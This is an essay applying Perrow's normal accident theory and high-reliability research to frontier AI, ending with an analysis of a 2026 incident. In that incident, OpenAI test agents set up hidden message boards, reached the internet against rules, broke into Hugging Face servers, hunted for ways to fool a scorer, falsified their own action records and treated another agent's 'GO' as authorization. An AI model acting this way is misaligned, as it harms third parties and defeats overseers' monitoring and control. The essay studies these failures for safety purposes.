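Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, has criticised both schools. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argued that the Berkeley group's successful organizations were mostly neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors, limits how one sector can affect another, and keeps planes far apart, so a controller usually has time to fix a mistake. Leveson and her colleagues concluded that the safety of such systems supports Perrow.

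That seems right for air traffic control. The Berkeley group itself noted that controllers stay deliberately far from the limits by following fixed rules, such as keeping planes five miles apart. The carriers are a better case against Perrow. An approaching plane can circle and try again, at least in peacetime, but once it has caught the cable there is no slack. So the carriers show that an organization can manage tight coupling in a part of its work that it understands very well.

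A more serious limit is that the sailor on deck can make only one decision, to stop a landing. This is nearly always safe because the plane can go round again, and he doesn't need to know what is happening on the rest of the ship. Leveson and colleagues contrast this with a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. The operators at Three Mile Island were in a worse position. They feared that leaving the pumps on would break a pipe, but cutting them back starved the core of water. Even with the authority to decide for themselves, they would not have known which to do.

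The organizations also understood their technology unusually well. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that the people in them "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". In an interactively complex system, people lack much of this knowledge. Dulac and colleagues offer the space shuttle as a contrast. Foam had been breaking off its fuel tank for two decades without anyone fully understanding why. NASA also had more than 3,000 waivers in force on a list of just over 4,000 critical components, and each waiver let the shuttle fly with a potential problem unresolved.

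The technology also changed little. Air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and aircraft carriers were slow to adopt improvements such as the angled deck. A company that competes by introducing new technology, as AI developers do, can't easily keep its methods unchanged for decades.

The group also picked organizations for their good safety records and then looked for what they had in common, so it could not tell whether organizations with bad records did the same things. Perrow describes the reverse mistake in *Accidents, Normal*. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident will blame them, but nobody checks the plants that had A and B and no accident. Roberts classed an organization as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any organization still in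 business would qualify, since most hazardous operations could in principle go wrong every second.

The first chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research covered subunits, which may not represent the larger organizations around them. Flight operations are one part of what a carrier does, and the carrier is one part of a navy. This matters because the people on deck don't set the budget or decide how long training lasts.

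The carrier studies still count against Perrow's third step, that no organization can combine discipline with local freedom, because the Navy combined them. But people on the carriers knew which action was safe, and Perrow was mainly worried about systems in which nobody knows this for some crucial minutes.

### Nuclear weapons as the hardest case

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the American political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. This history should have favored the high-reliability school. The armed forces had discipline, money, round-the-clock training and a very strong reason to avoid an accident, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sagan himself initially believed that a serious accident was unlikely.

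He first set out what each theory predicts. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reproduces the comparison, and the table below gives the main points.

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Leaders give it priority | It competes with other goals |
| **Redundancy** | It makes a reliable system out of unreliable parts | It adds complexity, hides faults and encourages risk-taking |
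| **Culture** | Shared values lead people on the spot to respond well | The intense discipline this takes is incompatible with democratic values |
| **Training** | Constant exercises keep operations reliable | Nobody can train for what they haven't imagined or find politically unwelcome |
| **Learning** | People learn from accidents and simulations | People deny responsibility, report falsely and rewrite history |

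Sagan concluded that the American system had every characteristic in the right-hand column. His evidence included indiscipline, alcoholism, drug abuse and mental illness among people who worked with the weapons, even though the services tried to screen for such problems.

Borrie finds the same pattern in *Command and Control*, a later book by the journalist Eric Schlosser. In 1961 two four-megaton bombs fell from a B-52 bomber over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One began its detonation sequence, and every safety device failed except one low-voltage switch. In September 1980 a technician dropped a tool in the silo of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas. The tool bounced and pierced the missile's skin, causing a fuel leak. The missile exploded, but its warhead did not detonate.

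Damascus looks more like a component failure accident than a normal accident, because each step followed plainly from the one before. It better fits Sagan's account of competing goals. The United States had kept the Titan in service longer than was safe, as a bargaining chip in arms control talks with the Soviet Union. In the 1970s the Air Force also resisted safety devices that scientists at Sandia National Laboratory had proposed for its warheads, because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

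The false alarms at NORAD, the headquarters that watched for attacks on North America, are closer to what Perrow had in mind. In November 1979 a tape of an exercise scenario set off a nuclear alert because people took it for a real attack. High-reliability theorists recommend constant exercises, and here an exercise caused the danger. In June 1980 a computer chip failed, and NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. It took some time to establish that the alarm was false.

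The Berkeley solution of letting anyone stop the operation is much harder to apply here, because officers who receive such a warning have no equivalent of waving off a plane. Standing down is safe if the alarm is false, but it conflicts with the purpose of the system if the attack is real. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command whom Borrie quotes, found that measures for fast, deliberate use competed with measures against accidental use, especially in a crisis.

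### Perrow's reply

La Porte, Rochlin and Perrow argued over Sagan's findings in 1994. La Porte and Rochlin said that the two theories were a false dichotomy and that the critics were attacking a straw man. Their objection has some merit, since La Porte and Rochlin had never denied that accidents were normal in most such organizations. According to *Learning Processes for crisis management* (2021), Perrow's message was that confidence in managing these systems is an illusion.

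*Accidents, Normal* gives Perrow's reasons more fully. He thought Sagan had strengthened the theory by adding that people have limited attention and knowledge, which matters more in a system full of uncertainty, and that they belong to groups with their own interests. In the nuclear forces, training was ineffective, people often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they drew made matters worse. Production pressure and what Perrow calls "macho" values took priority over safety. So even if the recommended practices would work, the organizations that most need them may not follow them.

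In another exchange fifteen years later, Perrow also held that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organization follows high-reliability practices, according to *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to him. He insisted that complexity and coupling don't depend on how long a system has been operating. That fits poorly with his own example of the *Torrey Canyon*, whose captain tightened the coupling in a single voyage by using up his slack.

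These two replies correspond to Perrow's political and structural grounds for abandoning a technology. Sagan gives the political reply decent support. The structural reply is probably true, but it leaves open how much the Berkeley practices help. If they cut an organization's yearly chance of an accident from one in 100 to one in 10,000, people alive today would be much safer. For the structural reply to count against these practices, Perrow would have to show that they can't lower the risk very far.

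### Skill or luck

No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in about eighty years, and no false alarm has started a war. Leveson and colleagues remark that the near misses Sagan described could show either that people were lucky or that the system was well defended.

A rough calculation shows why the record doesn't settle this. Suppose that an optimist puts the chance of an accidental detonation or war at one in 1,000 a year, and a pessimist puts it at one in 100. The optimist would expect eighty years without one with a probability of about 92 percent, and the pessimist with a probability of about 45 percent. The clean record therefore favours the optimist, but only by about two to one. Someone who began undecided between them should now be about two-thirds confident in the optimist, and should still expect a 23 percent chance of disaster over the next eighty years. (The calculation assumes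 that the yearly risk stays constant, which it surely hasn't.)

Near misses add information, but people disagree about how to interpret them. Borrie reprints a list of 13 incidents of near nuclear use, compiled by the research institute Chatham House. Some were political crises rather than accidents in Perrow's sense. If each incident had a one in 20 chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all 13 was about 51 percent. At one in 100, it was about 88 percent. Which estimate is closer depends on how near each incident came to nuclear use, and we can't work that out from the fact that none ended in it.

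The switch that prevented a nuclear detonation at Goldsboro was designed to do so, which is evidence of skill rather than luck. But the other safety devices failed together, which suggests that they were less independent than they looked, and it would be rash to assume that the switch was much more reliable. According to Borrie, American designers did not understand some of the ways an accident could set off a weapon until at least the 1960s. Luck is therefore the more convincing explanation for the absence of accidental nuclear detonations in the early years. Later designers knew more, so Goldsboro is weaker evidence about weapons built since.

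The false alarms are harder to classify. The Chatham House study found many cases in which organizational or technical systems failed or gave ambiguous signals, and only one person's judgement prevented nuclear use. A high-reliability theorist could cite these as examples of local judgement working, but the individuals had to go against the system around them, and someone else on duty might have gone along with it.

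Sagan thought the burden of proof should fall on people who expect nuclear weapons to stay safe indefinitely. He wrote that they should not rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed". Placing the burden on them is sensible when the evidence is this weak and the possible harm this great, but it doesn't show that the pessimist's estimate is correct.

### Changing the system instead of the people

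Perrow and the Berkeley group disagreed about redundancy, but both made it central to their arguments. Leveson and colleagues think both were wrong to do so. Redundancy protects against random failures, because a part and its backup will probably not break at the same moment, but it doesn't protect against a design mistake that affects both. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals, called O-rings, at the joint that failed, and the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. Having a backup had also helped persuade managers that it was safe to launch in the cold.

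An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, as with the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. When the lander extended its legs during its descent, the movement produced brief spurious signals, as engineers would have expected. The programmers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines, and the craft crashed. A second computer running the same software would also have shut off the engines.

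This case supports Perrow's view that interactions are the danger, although it doesn't fit his definition of a normal accident, which requires failures. It also suggests a remedy other than backups or better crews. Engineers can look for hazardous interactions in the design and remove them by simplifying it, loosening its coupling or taking out the hazard itself, as Leveson and colleagues recommend. For example, plugs can be shaped so that nobody can join the wrong wires. These measures don't require operators to understand a mysterious fault as it happens.

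They add that Perrow should have classified designs rather than whole industries. He put space missions among the complex and tightly coupled systems, but spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. Reactor designs seem to differ too, since Canada's are more tolerant of errors. The physics of a nuclear reaction may leave little room for error, but engineers have some choice in how they design the plant.

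Perrow could accept much of this, since he recommended redesign as an alternative to abandonment. The remaining disagreement is about the drawbacks of safer designs. Simple and loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and sometimes can't do the job acceptably. Air traffic control has stayed safe partly by not changing, and Leveson and colleagues say this has brought air traffic close to gridlock. Even when engineers show that a safer design exists, owners still have to choose it over a cheaper or more powerful one.

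Nuclear weapons are the hardest case here too. Unlike a chemical company, which can replace a toxic ingredient and sell the same product, a country can't replace the explosive in a deterrent with something harmless, because it wants the destructive power. It can loosen the coupling by taking missiles off high alert, which would give officers more time to discover that a warning is false. Some governments and experts have long asked for this, but defenders of high alert want to avoid a slower response, and Borrie points out that an accidental detonation could happen without any alert. Leveson's objection is therefore strong when the hazard is a by-product of the technology but much weaker when the hazard is its purpose.

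### How well the theory predicts accidents

Even if engineers can't eliminate every hazard through design, Perrow's theory is useful only if it identifies the systems to worry about. Andrew Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that it does this badly. He says the theory covers very few accidents, its main concepts are ill-defined, and it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects. He also thinks it has little relevance to policy.

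The first charge is hard to dispute. Perrow himself estimated that system accidents made up at most 1 percent of event reports from American nuclear plants, and he didn't count Bhopal, *Challenger* or Chernobyl as system accidents. Since the worst disasters he discussed weren't system accidents, he could argue that the class may still contain the worst accidents only by appealing to disasters that haven't happened yet. That may be reasonable for nuclear weapons, but it's a weak basis for safety policy in a chemical plant, where preventing ordinary component failures would do far more good.

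The Berkeley group's own work illustrates the second charge. In a note explaining what a normal accident is, Rochlin and colleagues name Bhopal, Seveso, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as accidents in systems that meet Perrow's criteria. Perrow counts Bhopal and Chernobyl among the accidents that were not truly system accidents. If careful researchers who had read his book could disagree with him about such well-known cases, other people will struggle to use the category to decide which technologies to give up.

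Hopkins also objects to the attempts to rescue the theory by adding group interests and power, which he says replace the theory instead of expanding it. This objection applies to Perrow's use of Sagan. If nuclear forces are dangerous because the Air Force would rather buy new weapons than fix old ones, the explanation is the Air Force's priorities, and it would hold for a fairly simple weapon too. Le Coze (2015), in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, reports a related criticism, that the technological determinism of Perrow's book leaves too little room for social causes. Adding those causes explains accidents better, but it weakens the claim that complexity and coupling alone make them inevitable.

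Leveson and colleagues test the theory informally by comparing accident rates across Perrow's chart, and find a poor match. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the cell most prone to system accidents, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Mining is supposed to be less prone to system accidents, yet it has always been dangerous. They also cite the high accident rates of refineries and chemical plants, which they count as manufacturing.

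This comparison weakens Perrow's theory less than it seems to. Perrow put chemical plants in the dangerous cell, so he would expect them to have accidents. His theory concerns normal accidents, and miners mostly die in other kinds of accident. A proper test should count normal accidents separately and adjust for how much each industry operates. It should also compare similar hazards, as Leveson and colleagues themselves insist, because a bakery and an explosives factory could be equally complex without being equally dangerous.

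Perrow admitted a deeper problem with his chart in a footnote to the book. He might have inferred a system's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had accidents. If so, the chart can't be evidence that complexity and coupling cause accidents. He said that someone would have to test the scheme on new systems, with more rigorous concepts. One fair method would be to have engineers who don't know the plants' accident histories score the complexity and coupling of plants that handle the same materials, and then check whether the complex and tightly coupled ones had more accidents.

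Case studies can at least show that normal accidents happen to disciplined organizations. *Accidents, Normal* describes Scott Snook's study of how two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying UN peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. The weather was clear, the helicopters were on an announced flight plan, and the area had seen no enemy action for a year. The fighter pilots challenged the helicopters by radio and flew past once to inspect them. Snook traced the shooting to many small mistakes and misunderstandings, and to organizations that fitted together badly. More than 1,000 earlier flights had passed without such an accident. The armed forces then took hundreds of corrective steps, which Perrow considered largely irrelevant. The case shows that routine checks don't catch everything, but one accident isn't enough to estimate how often they fail.

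### The risk that remains

The Berkeley group's own figures give a better idea of how much risk remains in a very good organization. Experienced carrier crews estimated that the whole American fleet had made six or seven serious errors in setting the arresting gear in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million settings. That is superb work by young people under great pressure, but it still amounts to an error that could destroy a plane about every three years.

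The Navy can accept that rate because the damage is limited to an aircraft and perhaps its crew. If each error set off a nuclear warhead, nobody would call the organization reliable, even if its people performed just as well. The Berkeley studies and Perrow's argument are therefore easier to reconcile than the debate suggests. Good management can make accidents very rare, but even very rare accidents can be unacceptable when each one does enough damage.

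Carrier crews also became this good by having accidents. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy's written guidelines as a "book of historical errors". They expected the Soviet Navy, which was then fitting out its own large carrier, to lose lives while learning to operate the ship unless it was remarkably lucky. An organization can't learn this way from a failure that must not happen even once. It has to learn from near misses and simulations instead, and Sagan found people denying responsibility and drawing the wrong lessons in such cases.

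Suppose society will accept at most a 1 percent chance of some catastrophe over a century. The yearly chance must then be no more than about one in 10,000. Establishing this from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. An industry with hundreds of similar plants could in principle collect that many plant-years, but a country has only one nuclear command system. Its operators may run it well for decades, but to show that it is safe enough they would have to understand how it could fail. That understanding is hardest to get in the systems Perrow calls complex.

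## Whether frontier AI is complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense

Perrow died in 2019, before any of today's frontier AI systems existed, so other people have had to place them on his chart. (Edo Segal, not Perrow, wrote the book *Charles Perrow — On AI*, partly with an AI model.) Those who have tried mostly agree that AI is complex. Whether it is also tightly coupled depends on whether "AI" means a trained model, the company that builds and tests it, or the AI agents that now work across the internet.

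### Early applications of the theory

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, approached normal accident theory from law. He argued that a technology can upset stable governance if it spreads quickly across industries or its makers compete hard, and he counted AI as one.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, expected more normal accidents as AI components become more complicated and do more of the work, because operators find it harder to follow the whole system. Their best example, which predates modern AI, is the adaptive controller, a device that adjusts its own settings while it runs a machine. During long calm periods, its input varies too little to keep those settings accurate, so they drift until the machine begins to oscillate violently. The oscillation supplies the missing variety, the controller corrects itself, and everything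 looks normal again. Designers couldn't predict this fault, called bursting, because it appeared only when the controller was running a real plant.

Williams and Yampolskiy also had doubts about an obvious remedy, having AI systems explain their own mistakes. Operators would rely on such an explanation as they rely on an instrument, and a misleading instrument can be worse than none, as it was at Three Mile Island.

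In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed the AI of the time in the complex but loosely coupled cell of Perrow's chart, with universities. They expected future AI to become more tightly coupled, closer to nuclear plants. Older translation software worked in several steps, with checks between them that could catch an error, whereas newer software uses a single network whose intermediate stages nobody can inspect. But in 2023 few systems passed one model's output straight into another. Their example of tighter coupling was a language model connected to the brakes and steering of a self-driving car. They suggested loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation.

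They added two properties to Perrow's, availability and incompleteness. A reactor is hard to obtain, but many people can run an AI model on ordinary hardware, so an accident could start almost anywhere. AI systems are incomplete in that they work only up to a certain level of accuracy and often fail in unfamiliar settings.

Bianchi and colleagues then wrote that abandoning AI "is not an option", but gave little argument for this beyond the hopes and economic plans that people have attached to AI. Their claim is about the cost of alternatives and doesn't follow from anything they showed about complexity or coupling. They also assumed that AI posed no fatal risks in the near future, partly because AI systems could not take up tasks they weren't designed for, a reason that no longer held three years later.

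### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with a longer technical report. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the investigation's scope, so the evidence about who at the company knew what, and when, comes only from OpenAI.

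The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

The trouble began in May, during training, when an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note for other agents on a shared internal service that supplied software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By late May some agents had reached the internet, which was forbidden, and an internal team had noticed both this and the message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run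 whose agents were exchanging messages through the service, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

The service crashed on July 4. OpenAI repaired it, incidentally erasing the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents set up a new board the next day. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13, running code on dozens of the company's servers and obtaining some private data.

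According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers and were mostly searching Hugging Face for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. In their written reasoning, they assumed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

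Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alarm alerted OpenAI to separate activity inside its network, and on July 20 it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

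### A trained model

A trained model is highly complex but, taken by itself, loosely coupled. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion numerical settings. Nobody chooses these settings one by one, and developers can't reliably predict from them how a model will respond to an unfamiliar input. Williams and Yampolskiy point to image classifiers that do well on every standard test but fail when someone alters a single pixel.

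Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that calling a large model a single component hides the many components and human decisions inside it. This is a reply to the objection that Perrow's complexity is about parts affecting one another, and that a model is only one part. The reply seems right, because Perrow cared about whether the people in charge can follow what is going on, and treating the model as one part doesn't make it easier for them to follow.

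The coupling is loose because a model does nothing until someone gives it an input, and its output has no effect until a person or program acts on it. Someone who gets a bad answer can ignore it. Bianchi and colleagues therefore put the AI of 2023 in the correct cell, at least for models that only answer questions.

### A developer's training, testing and release

Perrow classified research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, and a frontier AI developer mostly fits that description too. It may be more complex than the firms he had in mind, because a fault in one stage of development can become part of the product.

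The July incident shows how this can happen. During the weeks when the first message board existed, OpenAI was training the model that later drove the attack. It found that unauthorized communication between agents became more common over a training run that contributed to this model. It thinks the behaviour began as a by-product of deliberately teaching agents to collaborate on shared tasks. When engineers repaired the service in July, they fixed only the part of the problem outside the model, and the agents soon found another way to leave messages. Unlike a stuck valve at a power plant, a flaw in training can, in effect, lead other parts of the system to learn the same fault.

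However, few of Perrow's signs of tight coupling are present. Developers can pause a training run, change the order of the work, and go back to a saved copy of the model if something goes wrong. A developer racing a competitor may use up much of this slack, as the captain of the *Torrey Canyon* did to catch a tide, but it does so by choice.

### Agents and online services

The wider network of AI agents and online services is complex, and tightly coupled in places. Of the three, it comes closest to the combination that Perrow expected to cause normal accidents.

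A software-supply service that turns into a message board is an unusually clear case of an unplanned interaction. Nobody designs the network as a whole when it spans several companies.

Recent work on groups of agents suggests that testing them one at a time misses much of the danger. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that an agent built on a language model has the model's unpredictability and makes a series of decisions, so errors can compound. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes a threshold beyond which individually reliable models become unstable together. *EAIR* (2026) cites a study of fifteen risks that arise between agents, including conformity and deference to authority. In that study, these risks appeared fairly often, and safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them.

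*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "strong coupling" among the dangers, but uses the term slightly differently from Perrow, to describe agents so closely linked and so similar that bad behaviour spreads quickly among them. Perrow was concerned with a lack of slack, which can occur even when a system's parts are all different. Similarity can still reduce slack, because copies of one model tend to respond to the same message in the same way. About 95 percent of the agents in the July attack were copies of one model. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board after the attack began, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in.

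The attack also spread fast. Early on July 11 one agent found a way to get private data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents then switched from other projects to the attack. By the afternoon one of them was running commands on the servers.

The network also had buffers. Hugging Face noticed the intruders and, according to Dubach's summary, cut off their access on July 13. Many of the agents' runs had already ended by the morning of July 12, including those of every agent Wijk and colleagues identified as a central coordinator. The network is tightly coupled where agents can act on a system faster than its owners notice, but not everywhere.

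### Stopping a training run and stopping a reactor

One argument against applying Perrow's theory to AI is that people can switch AI off. A reactor still produces heat after a shutdown, so its operators must keep cooling it even if they no longer understand what is wrong. A training run needs no such attention, because if a developer cuts the power, the model is a file on a disk. After the July incident, OpenAI shut down the model responsible and held back some of its other training, and the downsides it reported were engineering effort and delay. Training a model is more loosely coupled than almost any process in heavy industry by Perrow's test of whether a process can wait.

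The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* extends this kind of argument to the whole economy. ("Normal" here means ordinary, unlike in Perrow's theory.) The essay distinguishes between AI methods, the applications built on them, and people's adoption of those applications. Because each moves at its own pace, the essay predicts that AI will take decades to transform society and that people and organizations will keep most of the control. If that's right, there is a good deal of slack between a laboratory advance and society's dependence on it.

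The July timeline partly supports the objection. WeLiveSecurity (2026), a security company's blog, reports that a presentation at the Black Hat conference dispelled the idea that the attack was very fast. Three days passed between the new message board and the break-in, whereas the steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry within minutes.

But an off switch gives people slack only if someone uses it before the harm is done. The slack in a system that people can switch off is roughly

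time until irreversible harm − (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop).

The agents broke into Hugging Face three days after the new message board appeared on July 8, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs about eleven days after the board appeared. The slack was therefore about minus eight days, almost entirely because nobody had noticed. Some of the harm was also hard to reverse. One agent copied private data into a public dataset, and deleting such a copy does not help if someone has already read it.

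The same calculation looks much better with monitoring. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July that would have left about a day to spare, so the process had enough slack, but OpenAI failed to use it.

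Faster agents could remove that slack. A 30-minute rule that works when harm takes three days is useless when it takes ten minutes. OpenAI says it wants to move to fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which suggests that it doesn't expect human responders to stay fast enough. Automatic shutdown is the kind of prescribed, immediate response that tight coupling demands in Perrow's theory. It is also another safety device, with its own ways of failing.

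Relying on AI agents could also remove slack. A company can stop a test because nobody relies on it. If agents were running a hospital's supplies or a bank's payments, stopping them would do harm straight away, much as cutting off a reactor's cooling does. And once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't switch off the copies.

The objection is therefore very strong for training and fairly strong for testing inside a company. It gets weaker as agents gain access to other people's systems and as people come to depend on those agents. But developers and their customers decide how much access to give agents and whether to require a person's approval first, whereas the heat in a reactor core is unavoidable. Tight coupling is thus easier to avoid in AI than in nuclear power, if people are willing to accept slower and less useful agents.

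### Whether the incident was a normal accident

The Foundation for American Innovation published its commentary *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* on August 17, 2026, nine days before the two detailed reports on the incident. Based on those reports, the incident meets some of Perrow's criteria but not others.

| Perrow's criterion | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Several failures interact | Met. Unsolvable tasks, a flawed shared service, a very persistent model and missing monitors all contributed. |
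| Designers did not foresee the interaction | Partly met. Staff had seen the message board and the internet access, but apparently did not expect an attack by hundreds of agents. |
| Operators cannot understand it in time | Mostly failed. Responders had identified the use of the message board two weeks before the attack. |
| No slack to intervene | Mostly failed. There were days to act, and the tests could have stopped at little cost. |
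| Everyone tries very hard to play safe | Failed. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards and without its monitors. |

The case for calling the attack a normal accident is strongest on the first criterion. Agents had less reason to cheat when their task was solvable, and they could not have cheated together without the shared service. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. If any one of these conditions had been different, the attack might well not have happened.

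The reports also show that the events were hard to understand, which gives Perrow some support. Agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found such changes in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. The changes they saw were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. The misleading light at Three Mile Island was wrong because of its wiring, whereas here the agents were altering the records of their own behaviour. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They often found its work unreliable and said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

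But OpenAI could have prevented the attack without understanding those transcripts. It could have stopped the run on June 27, or kept the tests closed in July until it knew how the message board had come about. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the board may have looked like a curiosity at the time. The incident wasn't a normal accident in Perrow's later, strict sense, but Three Mile Island doesn't fit that sense well either. In both cases, the owners of a complex system had not tried as hard as they could to prevent an accident, so the two accidents support his political ground for abandonment better than his structural one.

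### Organizational drift

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are prone to this kind of failure however capable their systems become. They take the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's O-rings on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. People can drift into danger this way while following every procedure and believing they are being careful.

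They identify four mechanisms in the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents, and see each of them in AI development:

- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof to whoever is asking for a delay. AI developers compete with one another, and their governments compete too.
- People treat earlier success as evidence of safety. If a model passes its tests and nothing terrible follows, its successor gets the benefit of the doubt.
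- Information about danger gets stuck in one part of an organization. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, although nobody has to be hiding anything.
- Independent oversight weakens. AI developers largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did some of the work of certifying the 737 MAX for its regulator.

Barkett and colleagues mention the Hugging Face incident under earlier success, as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical, but it is a much better example of structural secrecy. One team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June, but according to the company, its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the crash in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

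The advice on June 27 to let the run continue also looks like normalization, since staff had found a breach of the rules and decided it was acceptable. But one decision isn't enough to show drift, which would require a series of decisions in which the company tolerated more and more. The published timeline is too short to show such a series.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. The three disasters they chose can show how drift works, but not how often it ends badly. They suggest a useful test, which is to examine what prompted developers to revise their safety policies. The revisions should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is drifting. OpenAI's changes after July followed an accident, so they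 count as learning, though it would have been better to learn from the warnings.

Kroll and colleagues go further and call it a misconception that disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima came from unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew about the hazards but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. Although they cite Perrow with approval, their view is close to the opposite of his structural argument. It does agree with what he said about most of these accidents. Their view fits July 2026 rather well, but it's too strong as a general rule, because a warning may stand out only in hindsight, as Perrow said of those before Three Mile Island.

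Their remedies are organizational, such as senior safety posts and rewards for "curmudgeons", their term for people who habitually look for what could go wrong. They object to treating safety as a property of the model, and reject questions about risk "from AI" when these distract from the systems around it. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also considers the July incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. This view is partly right, since better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented the incident, but it wrongly suggests that the agents were ordinary components.

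### Components that pursue goals

In Perrow's theory, failures coincide by chance, as they did at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open. An AI agent, by contrast, can search for a combination of weaknesses that lets it achieve its goal, and it can keep searching.

If a barrier fails against one attempt in 10,000, a single random fault will almost certainly not get through. But across 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent (1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63). When agents share what they find, one success is enough for all of them. The July agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

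This also makes Perrow's distinction between component failures and system failures harder to apply. An agent that cheats on a test may be doing what its training rewarded, so it's unclear whether any part of it has failed. The parts of the Mars Polar Lander also met their specifications, but its software did not look for another way to shut off the engine when the first was unavailable.

The systems Perrow studied included people with goals. Managers wanted production, and Sagan added that groups inside an organization have interests of their own, so the theory can account for some conflict. But the operators it describes are mostly trying to keep the plant safe and failing to understand it, and the theory barely covers components that work to get around the safeguards. Computer security is better suited to that problem because its practitioners assume that an opponent will look for the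 weakest point.

Agents also passed goals to one another. OpenAI describes an agent that wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. Neither had the authority to give or receive such permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their refusals did not end the attack, whereas a sailor on an aircraft carrier who signals danger can stop the landings.

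Goal-directed components make an accident more likely than chance alone would, but unlike valves, they can be trained. Developers can train agents to stop when a task is impossible and to ignore instructions from strangers, and OpenAI says it is now doing so. If this training works, agents will be less likely to test the barriers around them. Developers combine it with other safeguards because nobody can yet be sure that it works.

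### Safeguards that fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this strategy, which engineers call defence in depth. No single safeguard has to be perfect, because a disaster happens only if all of them fail at once. The strategy gives less protection if the safeguards fail for the same reasons.

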